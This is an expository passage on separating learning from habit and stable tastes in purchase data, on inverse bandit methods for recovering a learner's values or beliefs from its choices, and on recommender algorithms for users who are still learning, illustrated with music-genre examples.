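### Learning, habit and stable tastes

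Crawford and Shum infer risk aversion from patients' tendency to stay with a drug. They assume that patients' expectations are right on average, so a first prescription should disappoint about as often as it pleases. Without risk aversion, patients should be no more likely on average to choose the drug after using it than before, but in the data they were much more likely to. Doctors who renew prescriptions out of habit would produce the same result. Crawford and Shum tested for differences between doctors and found very little evidence of them, but they had only limited prescribing histories. The test also would not detect a habit that all doctors shared.

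Stable differences between people can look like learning too, just as they could explain why loyal supermarket shoppers rarely switched. In one hypothetical population, half of shoppers choose a new yogurt on 90 percent of trips, the other half choose it on 10 percent, and these rates never change. Among shoppers who chose it on their first trip, 82 percent choose it on the second. On the third trip, the figure is 89 percent among those who chose it on both earlier trips and 50 percent among those who chose it on only one. In a second population, every shopper starts with a 50 percent chance of choosing the new yogurt, and that chance then moves to the same 82, 89 or 50 percent because each purchase teaches them something or forms a habit. The two populations produce the same sequences equally often, and one can extend the second population's rule to match the first over any number of trips.

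Ching and colleagues cite a general result of this kind, which the econometrician Gary Chamberlain published in 1984. In discrete choice models, a sufficiently flexible pattern of differences between people can always explain an apparent effect of past choices on later ones. Evidence of learning therefore always depends on assumptions about how people differ and how they learn.

A shop could tell the two yogurt populations apart by giving the new yogurt to randomly chosen customers. Their later purchases would stay the same in the first population but rise in the second. However, this experiment would not show whether customers had learned that they liked the yogurt or had merely got used to it.

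The order of past purchases can help distinguish learning from habit and a taste for variety. In the basic learning model, a buyer's knowledge depends on how many times they have used each brand and how it went, but not on when they used it. Habit makes people more likely to repeat their latest purchase, while a taste for variety makes them less likely to. Someone who bought an old yogurt twice and then a new one twice would lean towards the new one out of habit and towards the old one for variety. The test is imperfect because people who switch to a brand and stay with it probably liked it, so the order also reflects their experience. People also forget, and a learning model that allows for forgetting gives recent purchases more weight, as habit does.

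Variety seeking is especially easy to confuse with learning when each person makes only a few choices. A shopper who tries a new yogurt and then goes back to the old one may have disliked it or may simply have wanted a change. Telling these apart takes a longer purchase history, because a variety seeker will probably buy the new yogurt again after a while and someone who learned that they dislike it probably will not.

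Models with very different mechanisms can fit the same purchases. Researchers have explained ketchup buying with one model in which people learn about quality, partly from prices, and another in which people stock up when prices are low. According to Ching and colleagues, the two models fit almost the same data about equally well and predict similar responses to a price cut.

Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010) tried a simpler test. They reasoned that if learning explains why people repeat their last purchase, this tendency should weaken as they gain experience. They found no such weakening for margarine or frozen orange juice and took this as evidence against learning. Ching and colleagues reply that the test cannot support that conclusion, because when buyers know little, a purchase can make the next one more or less likely, depending on how the product turned out. The test also assumes that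 the effect of experience changes in a straight line, whereas in a learning model it levels off.

That reply shows that the result fits learning as well as habit, but it isn't evidence for learning. Two of Ching and colleagues also created the model being criticised, so they have an interest in the dispute. They are equally sceptical of a compromise by Osborne (2011), who added the previous purchase to a learning model of detergent choice and found both learning and what he called switching costs. The added term could also reflect habit, detergent people already had at home, or extra weight given to their latest experience.

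Better evidence comes from markets that people enter for reasons unrelated to taste. Parents start buying nappies when their first child is born, and they have little experience with them. In a 2012 study of nappy purchases, Ching, Erdem and Keane found that learning and deliberate trial mattered a good deal, and stocks at home much less. In another study, parents tried more brands around the time their baby needed a larger size. A baby's growth is unlikely to change its parents' general liking for variety, so this finding supports the idea that they tried brands to learn about them.

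### How far ahead do buyers look?

The size of the information bonus depends on the discount factor, which is very hard to estimate. Erdem and Keane's estimate for detergent was 1.001 a week, with a standard error of 0.02, and even an error that small compounds into a large one over a year. At 0.961, two standard errors below the estimate, a benefit a year away would be worth 13 percent of the same benefit today. At 0.995, the value they eventually imposed, it would be worth 77 percent. Crawford and Shum set the discount factor at 0.95 per prescription without trying to estimate it.

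To estimate it, researchers need something that changes how useful knowledge of a product will be later without changing the pleasure of using the product now. The detergent model uses the variability of a brand's price and the frequency of its advertising. A streaming service might use films that are about to leave its catalogue. Finding out that you like a film is less useful if you cannot watch it again, so curiosity should contribute less to views in its last week. But announcing that a film is leaving might attract viewers, and the service would have to allow for that.

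The 2012 nappy study addressed the easier question of whether buyers look ahead at all. It replaced the future part of the value equation with a flexible function of what buyers would know after each choice, and tested whether that function affected their choices. This method avoids assuming exactly how people plan, but it cannot measure the discount factor.

Shortcuts for separating trial from taste can also mislead. Chintagunta, Goettler and Kim (2012) found that doctors were less likely to prescribe a new drug if sales representatives were going to visit them later. They suggested that these doctors were waiting for the visits to learn about the drug without putting a patient at risk. Ching and colleagues point out that representatives may spend more time on doctors who are reluctant to prescribe the drug, which could explain the pattern even if the doctors weren't looking ahead.

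### What a click log leaves out

These studies relied on several kinds of data that click logs usually lack, including prices. When a shopper pays a dollar more for an unfamiliar detergent, the researcher learns how much the shopper values its expected quality and the chance to learn about it, combined. On a flat-rate music service, every track costs the same, so the log has no comparable measure of what a listener gave up to try fado.

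Complete histories also matter. If the records begin after a household has already tried several brands, its established favourites look like the effect of recent purchases. Erdem and Keane had three years of data but used the first two to estimate what each household already knew. Crawford and Shum left out patients who appeared in the first six months, because many could already have been in treatment. A music service has the same problem with music that people knew before they joined, such as the carols that Spotify's log counted as discoveries.

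When someone has not yet bought a product, the researcher also needs to know whether they were aware of it. *Information, Consumer Choice and Firm Strategy in an Experience Good Market* (2008) distinguishes not knowing that a product exists from not knowing its quality before using it. Records of what a service displayed help with the first problem, but many logs contain only clicks.

A recommender also has far too many items for the full model. Describing a buyer's knowledge of each brand takes two numbers, an expectation and a degree of uncertainty, so seven detergents require 14. If each number could have ten values, there would be 100 trillion states of knowledge. Erdem and Keane calculated the value of the future at a sample of states and interpolated between them. That is feasible for seven brands but not for a catalogue of millions of tracks, unless the service groups them into a few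 genres or assumes a much simpler rule for how people explore.

Asking people what they think can make up for some of the missing data. In a 2005 study of computer buyers, Erdem and three colleagues combined purchases with ratings that people gave each brand in the months before buying. If ratings changed a lot after people consulted a source of information, the researchers could infer that people trusted that source. A music service could ask a small sample of listeners how much they expect to like a fado track and how sure they are, before and after they first play it. The answers would give the service direct estimates of *m* and *s*, which it could compare with what those listeners later played.

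## Inferring values from the choices of someone still learning

Structural models of consumer choice use prices and long purchase histories to estimate what a buyer knew. Suppose a music service has neither, and sees only the order in which a listener chose among jazz, fado and other genres. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) calls the task of recovering values from such a record the inverse bandit problem. The observer sees every choice a learner makes in a bandit but none of the rewards, and has to estimate each option's average reward. *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025) notes that this inverse problem has received much less attention than the learner's problem of choosing well.

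In 1998 the computer scientist Stuart Russell had already asked whether an observer could work out what an agent wants "by observation during, rather than after, learning". A learner's choices can reveal more than an expert's. An expert who already knows the best option and always picks it reveals only which option is best. If a listener plays only jazz, jazz could be worth 0.01 more than fado or 3 more, and the record would look the same. A listener who is still unsure keeps going back to fado until its disappointing results outweigh the remaining uncertainty. That takes only a few plays if fado is much worse than jazz and many if it is slightly worse, so how quickly the listener gives up on fado shows how large the difference is.

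### Reading values from the last switch

In an invented case, a listener always picks the genre with the highest total of average enjoyment so far plus a bonus of 2/√*n*, where *n* is the number of times they have tried it. After 100 plays of jazz and 16 of fado, the listener is going back and forth between the two, so the totals must be roughly equal:

$$m_{\text{jazz}} + \frac{2}{\sqrt{100}} = m_{\text{fado}} + \frac{2}{\sqrt{16}}$$

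The bonuses are 0.2 and 0.5, so the listener values jazz about 0.3 more. An observer who assumed Boltzmann choice would have taken the back-and-forth as a sign that the listener valued both equally.

The same reasoning corrects the error in the earlier fado example, where the listener chose the fado half the time after three plays. By then the fado's bonus had fallen to 0.5 and the jazz had none, so an observer who knew the bonus would correctly conclude that the listener expected to like the fado 0.5 less than the jazz.

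Guo and colleagues turn this into an estimator for learners who follow an upper-confidence-bound rule, which picks the option with the highest total of average reward and exploration bonus. The observer takes the most frequently chosen option as the best one and finds the last time the learner picked another option before returning to the best one. The other option had the higher total when the learner picked it, and the best option had the higher total when the learner returned. A single try changes the totals only slightly, so they were nearly equal at the switch, and the difference between the two bonuses is close to the difference in average reward.

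Values can also be inferred from the choices of a learner who works by elimination. Such a learner tries every remaining option in turn and drops one for good when its average falls two margins of error below the best average. The dropped option's value is therefore below the best by about twice the margin at its last try. If the margin after *n* tries is 2/√*n*, an option dropped after 64 tries is about 0.5 worse than the best, and one dropped after 16 is about 1.0 worse.

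The observer needs the size of the bonus to get these figures. If the bonus is *c*/√*n* and *c* is unknown, the gap between jazz and fado in the first example is 0.15*c*. If the listener abandoned a third genre after four tries, with jazz again at 100, its gap would be 0.4*c*. The third genre is then 2.7 times as far behind jazz as fado is, whatever *c* is. The observer can therefore rank genres for one listener, but can't compare them with those of another listener, who may have a larger bonus.

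Some learners reveal almost nothing about their preferences, even to an observer who knows exactly what rule they follow. A listener might play ten genres ten times each in random order, then play only the favourite from then on. The early plays don't depend on how much the listener enjoys each genre, so the record identifies only the favourite. Guo and colleagues use this kind of learner to show that a learner can perform well without leaving an informative record. For the record to be informative, the learner's choices have to respond to the rewards while it is still exploring.

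Counting how many times the learner tried each option is also not enough to infer values. Counts can rank the options, because learners of this kind try worse ones less often. But a simple formula that converts final counts into values ignores when the learner made each choice, so its error never shrinks, however long the record.

### The price of an informative record

Guo and colleagues prove a limit on what any observer can learn. For yes-or-no rewards with averages between one quarter and three quarters, they take one option and construct a second, very similar bandit in which only that option's average differs. In at least one of the two bandits, the observer's expected error for the option is at least

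$$\frac{1}{16}\min\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{E[n]}},\,1\right)$$

where *E*[*n*] is the expected number of times the learner tries the option. The limit applies even to an observer who sees every reward, because *n* noisy rewards can pin down an average only so well. The estimators for both kinds of learner come within a logarithmic factor of this limit. In other words, someone who knows the learner's rule and sees only the choices can do nearly as well as someone who sees the rewards too.

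But a good learner rarely tries poor options. If fado is 0.5 worse than jazz, a listener who plays it 16 times gives up 8 units of enjoyment, and the observer's estimate still has an error on the order of 1/√16, or 0.25. Halving that error takes 64 plays, for which the listener gives up 32 units. A listener who settles quickly on a favourite is better off, but the service learns less about everything the listener rejected.

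Under standard bandit rules, a learner tries a poor option a number of times that grows only with the logarithm of the record's length. Halving the error in that option's estimated value takes four times as many tries, which would mean lengthening a record of a thousand choices, for example, to a trillion. Guo and colleagues therefore include a setting that enlarges the learner's bonus and makes it explore more. That may be acceptable for a machine, but a music service cannot ask its listeners to hear more music they dislike to improve its estimates.

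The simulations agree with the theory. With two options worth 1 and 0.5, the values could be estimated more accurately from learners that gave up more reward by exploring. Learners that lost ten times as much reward gave estimates with about a tenth of the squared error. With four options evenly spaced between 0 and 1, the values of the worst options were the hardest to estimate because the learner dropped them soonest. A music service using this method would therefore learn most about the genres that nearly became a listener's favourites and least about those the listener quickly rejected.

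Guo and colleagues also tested the method on simulated experiments, based partly on real data, with up to 20 ways of charging a battery. Each way of charging was an option, and the battery's lifetime was the reward. Estimates of the lifetimes improved as the record grew longer. This is probably the most natural use of the method, because engineers often use a bandit algorithm to choose their next experiment and can look up exactly which algorithm they used.

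A catalogue has many more options than a set of charging methods. In *One Shot Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Linear Bandits*, Guha, James and colleagues (2024) extend the problem to large sets of options whose values depend on shared features. When a listener tries one fado track, that choice also provides evidence about similar tracks. Their learner eliminates options in phases, and they tested the method on simulations and on a sequence of choices built from MovieLens data.

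### Watching a learner without knowing its rule

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* shows that an observer who knows only that the learner does well in the long run can count on recovering only the best option. The proof uses a learner who picks the same option every time. This learner performs perfectly whether the other options are worthless or just as good, so no observer can tell which is true. To find the best option, the observer can simply guess the learner's most recent choice, and over time this guess does about as well as the learner.

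The same work obtains a stronger result for Boltzmann choosers whose estimates converge on the true values. The observer calculates each option's share of all past choices and takes its logarithm, as in the ordinary Boltzmann calculation. Early mistakes stay in the shares, but later choices gradually outweigh them. The bound on the error depends on how often the rarest option is chosen, and is 25 times larger at 1 percent of choices than at 25 percent.

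An exploration bonus that shrinks fast enough would also fade from such an average, but slowly. With the bonus from the earlier table, 1/√(1+*n*), the average bonus over the first 100 plays of the fado is 0.19, although the bonus on the hundredth play is only 0.10.

*Inverse Contextual Bandits Without Rewards* takes the opposite approach to Guo and colleagues. It discards the learner's early choices and imitates the later ones. Discarding more choices removes more of the learner's mistakes but leaves less data. The method suits an observer who wants to know what to do and doesn't need to know the learner's values. However, a recommender's catalogue keeps growing, and a listener who has settled on a favourite jazz album is a beginner again when a new fado album appears.

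The name "learning from a learner" comes from *Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019). The paper describes a French visitor, Bob, who watches his Japanese friend Alice learn a board game but cannot ask about the rules. As Alice improves, Bob sees which moves she drops and which she keeps, and he may work out the aim of the game well enough to beat her.

Their method compares successive versions of the learner's policy, which is how likely it is to pick each action in each situation. The method assumes that the learner evaluates its current policy and then shifts towards actions with higher long-term value, while keeping some randomness. If so, two successive policies and knowing how actions change the situation are enough to recover a reward function with the same best policy as the true one.

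Jacq and colleagues gave the observer 1,000 recorded moves after each of the learner's improvements in a small grid world where the best possible score was 5.68. When the learner followed the assumed rule, it had reached 4.18 by the end of the observation, and an observer trained on the recovered rewards scored 4.68. When the learner used Q-learning instead, the observer scored 3.65 and the learner 3.99, a difference well within the variation between runs. With this method, the observer also outperformed the learner in three of four simulated robot tasks.

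In the fourth task, a hopping robot, the observer ended up worse than the learner had been at the start of the observation. Jacq and colleagues suggest that the robot fell so often early in training that the observer inferred that lying on the ground was rewarding. If so, the observer made much the same mistake as a service that treats a burst of first plays as evidence of taste. Both infer value from something the learner did often only because it was still learning.

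The method is less useful for the fado problem than its name suggests. If a choice doesn't affect what situations come next, the formula reduces to

$$r(a) = \alpha \ln \pi(a) + \text{constant}$$

where π(*a*) is the latest probability of choosing *a* and α sets the amount of randomness. This is the Boltzmann formula run backwards, with α in place of 1/β. Jacq and colleagues' learner explores by being random, and has no extra attraction to options it knows little about. If a listener does have one, the formula adds it to the value of the music.

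### Recovering beliefs instead of values

In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) infer a learner's current beliefs instead of the true rewards. In their example, an observer watches a friend play slot machines and asks what the friend believes about each machine, which may differ from what it actually pays. *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (2021) had already reconstructed a learner's changing beliefs by repeatedly sampling the rewards the observer could not see. Petriconi and colleagues calculate beliefs directly from choice probabilities instead.

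They assume that the learner has a normal belief about each option, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and picks option *a* with probability

$$q_a = v\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - h}{\sigma_a}\right)$$

Here *v* is a fixed curve that rises from 0 to 1, and *h* is whatever threshold makes the probabilities add up to 1. For suitable curves, this closely approximates Thompson sampling, whose own probabilities have no formula that is easy to run backwards. Applying the inverse of *v* to both sides and subtracting one option from another removes the unknown threshold:

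$$\mu_{\text{jazz}} - \mu_{\text{fado}} = \sigma_{\text{jazz}}\,v^{-1}(q_{\text{jazz}}) - \sigma_{\text{fado}}\,v^{-1}(q_{\text{fado}})$$

The observer can calculate the standard deviations without seeing any rewards because, as in Erdem and Keane's model, they depend on the number of tries and not on how the tries turned out. The observer does need to know how uncertain the learner was at the start and how much single experiences vary.

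Suppose that the starting variance and the variance of single experiences are both 1, and that a listener has played jazz 99 times and fado three times. The standard deviations are then 0.1 for jazz and 0.5 for fado. If the listener now picks jazz 70 percent of the time and *v* is the cumulative normal curve, the inverse values are 0.524 for jazz and −0.524 for fado. The listener therefore believes jazz is better by 0.31. After 99 plays of each, the same 70 percent would imply a difference of only 0.10, because a listener this certain would choose jazz more often if the difference were larger.

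The result depends heavily on the curve. Petriconi and colleagues also use a curve from a method that is optimistic about uncertain options. With that curve, the same 70 percent implies a difference of 0.49 instead of 0.31, and an even split implies that jazz is better by 0.13, whereas the normal curve implies no difference. Only the optimistic curve attributes part of the fado's popularity to an information bonus, and a single set of choice probabilities is not enough to determine which curve is right.

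#### Why near-certain choices reveal little

The calculation becomes unstable when the listener chooses jazz almost every time. With the normal curve and standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5, a jazz share of 99 percent implies a difference of 1.40, and 99.9 percent implies 1.85. An error of 0.9 percentage points in the share therefore changes the estimate by 0.46, compared with about 0.01 near an even split. If the service has seen 100 choices, all of them jazz, the estimated difference is infinite.

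Petriconi and colleagues therefore run the calculation only on "relevant rounds", in which the learner picks something other than its most frequent choice and both options have at least a minimum probability. A higher minimum makes the estimates more stable but leaves fewer rounds to use. Relevant rounds become rare as the learner's choices settle, so the method works best early on, when novelty inflation is also largest.

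The observer still has to estimate the probabilities, and one choice reveals very little about the probability behind it. Petriconi and colleagues solve this mainly by assuming that the learner updates its beliefs only between batches of choices. The probabilities then stay fixed within a batch, so the observer can estimate them by counting choices. In their main simulation, learners made 20,000 choices among four options, in batches of 500, 1,000 or 2,000. According to their formula, batches of 500 put every estimated probability within about 9 percentage points of the true one, with 95 percent confidence. Batches of 2,000 reduce this margin to about 4 points.

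Over 100 simulated runs, larger batches generally gave more accurate estimates of the learner's beliefs, and with exact probabilities the method recovered them perfectly. Petriconi and colleagues also tried estimating the probabilities from a sliding window of the last 20, 50 or 100 choices while the learner kept updating its beliefs. In a window of 20, a single choice can change the estimated probability by 5 percentage points. Errors tended to shrink as the learner's beliefs settled, but the paper offers no guarantee for this version.

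In another test, the learners followed three other rules, including true Thompson sampling, while the observer assumed the optimistic curve. The errors were moderate with two or four options, and smallest for Thompson sampling. This is encouraging, but the observer had the exact probabilities, and the results include only runs in which the learner's probabilities stayed within 20 percentage points of those the observer's rule would have produced. With eight options, very few rounds were relevant, because two options can rarely have a probability of at least 40 percent each when there are six others.

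The observer can also misjudge how uncertain the learner was at first. When Petriconi and colleagues gave the observer a starting variance between a quarter and four times the true one, the errors were largest in the early rounds and generally shrank with more tries. This is a problem for a recommender because the early rounds are when an item is new.

#### What a recovered belief is good for

Even a perfectly recovered belief can differ from lasting value, because recovering it removes only the information bonus, one of the three parts of the gap described earlier. The mistaken expectation remains because it is part of the belief. Novelty pleasure also remains, because the formula has no separate term for it and counts any extra attraction as a higher expectation. If the listener expects 2.5 from the fado and enjoys its newness by 0.3, the method at best yields 2.8, even if the fado's lasting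 value is 2.3.

The two approaches are more similar than their aims suggest, because Guo and colleagues' estimator also tracks a belief, namely the difference between the learner's own averages at the last switch. They can call this an estimate of value because a learner's average is close to the true value after enough tries, though it may not be after only three plays of fado.

Beliefs are still useful because they help predict what the listener will choose next, whereas actual enjoyment would not predict this for a track the listener has misjudged. If one bad recording has convinced someone that they dislike fado, the service needs to know about that belief to explain why they skip it. It also needs to know how much they would actually enjoy fado to decide whether they should hear more.

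### Which assumptions hold for people using a recommender?

All of the learners in these experiments were algorithms, so the results don't show how well the methods work on people. The most important assumption is that the observer knows the learning rule. Some related methods assume even more. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020), the observer sees the internal parameters that determine the learner's behaviour, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) assumes that the observer knows the learner's update rule and the size of its steps. An observer can't look up a human listener's learning rule, and laboratory evidence suggests that people use a mixture of uncertainty bonuses and random exploration. People differ in both, and sometimes avoid uncertainty instead of seeking it.

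An observer who gets the sign of the bonus wrong can misjudge which genre a listener prefers. In the invented case with 100 plays of jazz and 16 of fado, a listener with a penalty of 2/√*n* instead of a bonus would alternate between the two genres when fado was worth 0.3 more than jazz. An observer who assumed a bonus would conclude that jazz was worth 0.3 more, an error of 0.6.

Random choices also cause errors in an estimator that depends on the last switch. If the same listener accidentally played one more fado track after reaching 400 plays of jazz, the observer would treat it as the last switch and raise the estimated gap from 0.30 to 0.39. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that people are known to randomise, but leave randomised learners to future work. Petriconi and colleagues allow for randomness but still need the learner's rule to be close to one they can invert.

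Stable rewards are a poor assumption for music. The Deezer studies found that interest in a new track rises over the first plays and later falls. Someone who drops a song after 50 plays may have tired of it. The inverse bandit calculation assumes the song's value to the listener never changed, so it would treat the switch as evidence about that fixed value. The assumption is more reasonable for detergent, or for a whole genre, where a listener can avoid boredom by changing tracks.

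Many repetitions are also more realistic for genres than for single items, since listeners often play a track only once. A regular listener may choose between jazz and fado hundreds of times a year. A service that infers preferences by genre gets enough repetitions, but it ignores differences between fado tracks unless it models the tracks' features, as Guha and colleagues do.

The batch method requires a listener to make 500 choices without learning anything from them, which no listener does. The service could pool listeners who have played fado equally often and calculate the share who choose it next. This would give plenty of data, but it would mix people with different beliefs, so the pooled share might describe none of them. The pool would also be skewed, because most people who have played fado eight times liked it at first.

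The definition of a bandit also assumes that every option is available at every turn. A recommender, however, decides what to offer, and usually offers less of what people skip. A listener may therefore stop playing fado because the service stopped offering it, and the observer would mistake the service's decision for the listener's. Exposure records allow the service to ignore occasions when fado was missing, but they cannot show when the listener would have stopped if it had still been offered.

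These methods are therefore most promising where people choose repeatedly from a small, steady menu, such as genres on a home page or dishes in a staff canteen, and the service has recorded most of their experience with it. The service could check its assumed learning rule by asking some users, at several points, how much they expect to like each option and how sure they are. If the inferred differences between options matched the stated ones after three tries as well as after thirty, the rule would be good enough to use on the other users. A match only after thirty tries would not help much, because by then the ordinary calculation would have little inflation left to correct.

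## Recommending to a user who is still learning

The methods in the previous section only observe the listener, but a recommender also decides what to play next, so it affects what the listener learns. It can correct a mistaken expectation by playing more fado to someone who has heard too little to judge, or make the mistake permanent by never playing fado again.

Chan and colleagues call this setting the assistive bandit. They proved that a person and a robot helper can settle on the worse of two options. In each round, the person requests an option based on the rewards from earlier rounds. The robot sees the request and picks an option, which may be a different one. The person then gets the reward from the robot's pick and learns from it. The robot never sees a reward, so the requests are its only evidence of what the person values.

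### How following requests can lock in a bad option

If the person already knows what every option is worth and usually requests the best one, the robot can do well by picking whatever the person has requested most often. The best option soon leads the count, and Chan and colleagues prove that the expected total loss stays bounded no matter how many rounds follow. In an ordinary bandit, where the chooser has to discover the values, even the best strategy's expected total loss grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

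Recommending whatever a user has requested most often can lock in the worse option if the user is still learning. In an invented example, jazz is always worth 3 to a listener, while fado tracks are worth 3.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The listener starts with fado and then requests whichever genre has the higher average so far. There is a 42 percent chance that the first fado track will be worth less than 3. If it is, the listener requests jazz next, and the service plays only jazz from then on, assuming that ties go to the latest request. Each new request for jazz increases its lead, and a service that treated these requests as informed choices would assign more and more confidence to the wrong answer.

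To address this, Chan and colleagues have the robot pick every option from time to time, less and less often but without ever stopping, and otherwise follow the most frequent request. They prove that the average loss per round then falls to zero if the person most often requests the option with the best average so far. In the example, the occasional fado tracks would eventually bring the listener's average for fado up to about 3.2, and the listener would start requesting it. The service could still be slow to respond, because its count includes all the old requests. A listener who had requested jazz 200 times would need to request fado about 200 times before it became the most frequent request.

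### Helping simulated learners

Chan and colleagues also ran simulations with four options and 50 rounds. Each option paid 1 or 0, with its own fixed chance of paying. The simulated people followed one of five learning rules:

- Epsilon-greedy picks the best option so far, apart from a random pick one time in ten.
- Win-stay-lose-shift repeats an option that has just paid and otherwise switches at random.
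- Thompson sampling works as described earlier.
- The upper-credible-limit rule adds an uncertainty bonus and some random noise, and researchers use it as a model of human choice.
- The Gittins index scores each option in a way that includes the value of learning more, and is optimal when future rewards count for less than present ones.

In the first test, two models estimated four values, each an option's chance of giving a reward, from just five of the person's choices. One model was given the person's learning rule. The other assumed that the person already knew all the values and chose the best option, apart from occasional random picks. Each model's score was the logarithm of the probability density it gave to the true values. The starting belief, that all values were equally likely, scores zero. In the second test, the researchers trained a robot under each assumption and measured how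 much its help changed the person's total reward over 50 rounds.

| Person's learning rule | Estimate, correct rule | Estimate, near-optimal assumption | Help, correct rule | Help, near-optimal assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | 0.49 | −0.23 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.95 | 0.13 | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.02 | −0.23 | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | 0.03 | −0.30 | +2.43 | +1.28 |
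| Gittins index | 0.94 | 0.20 | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Modelling the learning gave better estimates for every rule. For three of the five, the near-optimal assumption scored below zero, meaning its estimates were worse than those made without any choice data. Chan and colleagues mention two of these in their text, but their table also includes the upper-credible-limit rule. Five choices are very few, but a service often has no more than that for a new genre.

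The near-optimal assumption also made the robot's help worse than no help for four of the five rules. The exception was the upper-credible-limit rule, perhaps because many of that learner's bad choices really were random. Even with the correct model of the learner, the robot's help slightly harmed the Gittins learner, who was already choosing almost as well as possible. Chan and colleagues attribute this harm to imperfect training of the robot.

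A person who follows win-stay-lose-shift repeats an option after a reward and switches after no reward. This is a poor way to learn alone, because the person never settles on the best option. But a robot helping them can tell from each request whether the last option gave a reward, so it can learn which option is best. With this help, the total loss compared with always having the best option was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unaided learner. Across variants of the rules, people whose first five requests revealed more about the best option lost less with help (a correlation of −0.82). Similarly, a listener who asks for more fado after a good track and something else after a bad one may be easy to help, even if they would choose badly alone.

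A service will rarely know a listener's learning rule, so it matters how well robots did when they assumed the wrong one. In 16 of the 20 mismatched combinations of assumed and actual rules, the robot did better than one that assumed a near-optimal person, but in only nine did it do better than no help. Assuming epsilon-greedy learning helped every kind of learner except the Gittins one, while assuming the Gittins index helped only the upper-credible-limit learner. A rough model of learning is therefore usually better than assuming a near-optimal person, but giving no help may be better than either.

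In another version, the robot moves first and picks an option itself or lets the person choose. It sees the person's choice only if it gives up its turn. The trained robots tended to divide the 50 rounds into three stages. They first explored, picking options evenly so that the person could form a good estimate of each. They then observed, letting the person choose, and finally exploited what they had seen by picking the person's apparent favourite. Robots that assumed a near-optimal person skipped the first stage because, under that assumption, the person had nothing to learn from it.

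A music service could do the same by playing several tracks from each of four genres, letting the listener choose for a while, and then playing more of the listener's favourite genre. The evidence of taste would come from the second stage, because the service chose the tracks in the first. By the second stage, the listener would also know all four genres better and have less reason to choose one out of curiosity.

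### What acceptances and rejections reveal

Most recommenders suggest something, and the user takes it or leaves it. Yao, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users*, studied a system that recommends one item at a time and sees only whether the user accepts it. The user learns from each accepted item and keeps a confidence interval for its value. In its simplest form, the interval is

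$$\text{average so far} \pm \sqrt{\frac{2\alpha \ln N}{n}}$$

where *n* is the number of times the user has accepted this item, *N* is the number of acceptances of all items, and α is the user's tendency to explore. The user rejects an item only if the lower end of some other item's interval is at or above the upper end of this item's interval.

Suppose a listener's intervals are 3.0 to 3.6 for genre A, 2.4 to 3.2 for B and 1.0 to 2.8 for C. The listener accepts B, because B could be worth as much as 3.2 and A could be worth as little as 3.0. The listener rejects C, because C's highest plausible value, 2.8, is below A's lowest, 3.0.

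We learn very little when the listener accepts B. The middle of its interval is 2.8, compared with 3.3 for A, and the listener would accept both. The interval for a genre the listener has never tried has no upper limit, so the listener accepts any such genre, and that first acceptance is no evidence of its value. We learn more when the listener rejects C, because they must have tried it and now consider something else clearly better. Real skips are harder to interpret, since people also skip things they have never tried or because they are in a hurry.

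Yao and colleagues simulated a system that simply counted acceptances. It recommended all items equally often and then chose the one with the most acceptances. It ran for as long as their own algorithm needed with an allowed error of 5 percent. It found the best item 80 percent of the time with two items, but only 15 percent of the time with 100.

### Why the system should not act on early rejections

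A rejection can still be wrong if the user had bad luck with the best item early on. In this model, if the system starts eliminating items after *N* acceptances in total, its chance of ending up with the wrong one is at most about 2*K*/*N*<sup>α</sup>, where *K* is the number of items. With five items and α at 1, that limit is 10 percent after 100 acceptances and 1 percent after 1,000.

Their algorithm therefore has two phases. The first lets the user gain experience. The algorithm offers every item until the user has rejected each one once. After that, it offers one item repeatedly until the user rejects it, then moves on to the next, starting again when it reaches the end of the list. This phase eliminates no items and ends when the number of acceptances reaches (2*K*/δ)<sup>1/α</sup>, where δ is the allowed probability of error.

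In the second phase, the recommender always offers the item with the fewest acceptances and drops an item as soon as the user rejects it. In the example, the listener rejects C first. Once more trials have narrowed the intervals for A and B, perhaps to 3.2–3.4 and 2.7–2.9, the listener rejects B and only A remains.

If α is 1, the number of interactions needed in the hardest cases grows roughly in proportion to 1/δ, so reducing the allowed error from 10 percent to 1 percent can take about ten times as many. For a system that could observe the rewards, the number would grow with log(1/δ), so the same reduction would only double it. More generally, the worst-case number of interactions is of order δ<sup>−1/α</sup>, and Yao and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better. They construct two problems with different best items in which users are likely enough to respond identically until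 they have accepted nearly that many items. When they do, the system cannot tell the two problems apart from the responses alone.

A larger α makes the first phase shorter, because a user who is willing to explore does not give up on a good item after a few bad experiences. It makes the second phase longer, because the same user keeps accepting items that are only slightly worse than the best. Both effects appear in the average number of recommendations that the algorithm needed with five items:

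| Allowed error | α = 0.8 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 571 | 737 | 1,694 |
| 1% | 4,321 | 940 | 1,745 |
| 0.5% | 10,228 | 1,692 | 1,780 |

With α at 1, reducing the allowed error from 10 percent to 1 percent raised the average number of recommendations by only about 28 percent, far less than in the worst case. The numbers are still high for a person choosing music, since 940 recommendations at three a day would take about ten months. But the first phase is probably longer than it needs to be. With 20 items, α at 0.8 and an allowed error of 1 percent, the prescribed length led to 29,895 recommendations. A much shorter first phase cut this to 1,651, and the best item was still found 99.9 percent of the time.

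The algorithm also worked when some user behaviour was random. In one test with five items, users accepted or rejected at random a tenth of the time, and the system dropped an item only after several rejections (about nine for an allowed error of 5 percent). It found the best item 99.3 percent of the time. A service with good reason to believe that many skips are accidental could also require repeated rejections before dropping an item.

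### Using what items have in common

Hearing one fado track helps a listener judge the next, but a model that treats items as separate leaves this out. Yao and colleagues (2022) describe each item by its features and treat its value as a weighted sum of those features. Neither the user nor the system knows the weights at first.

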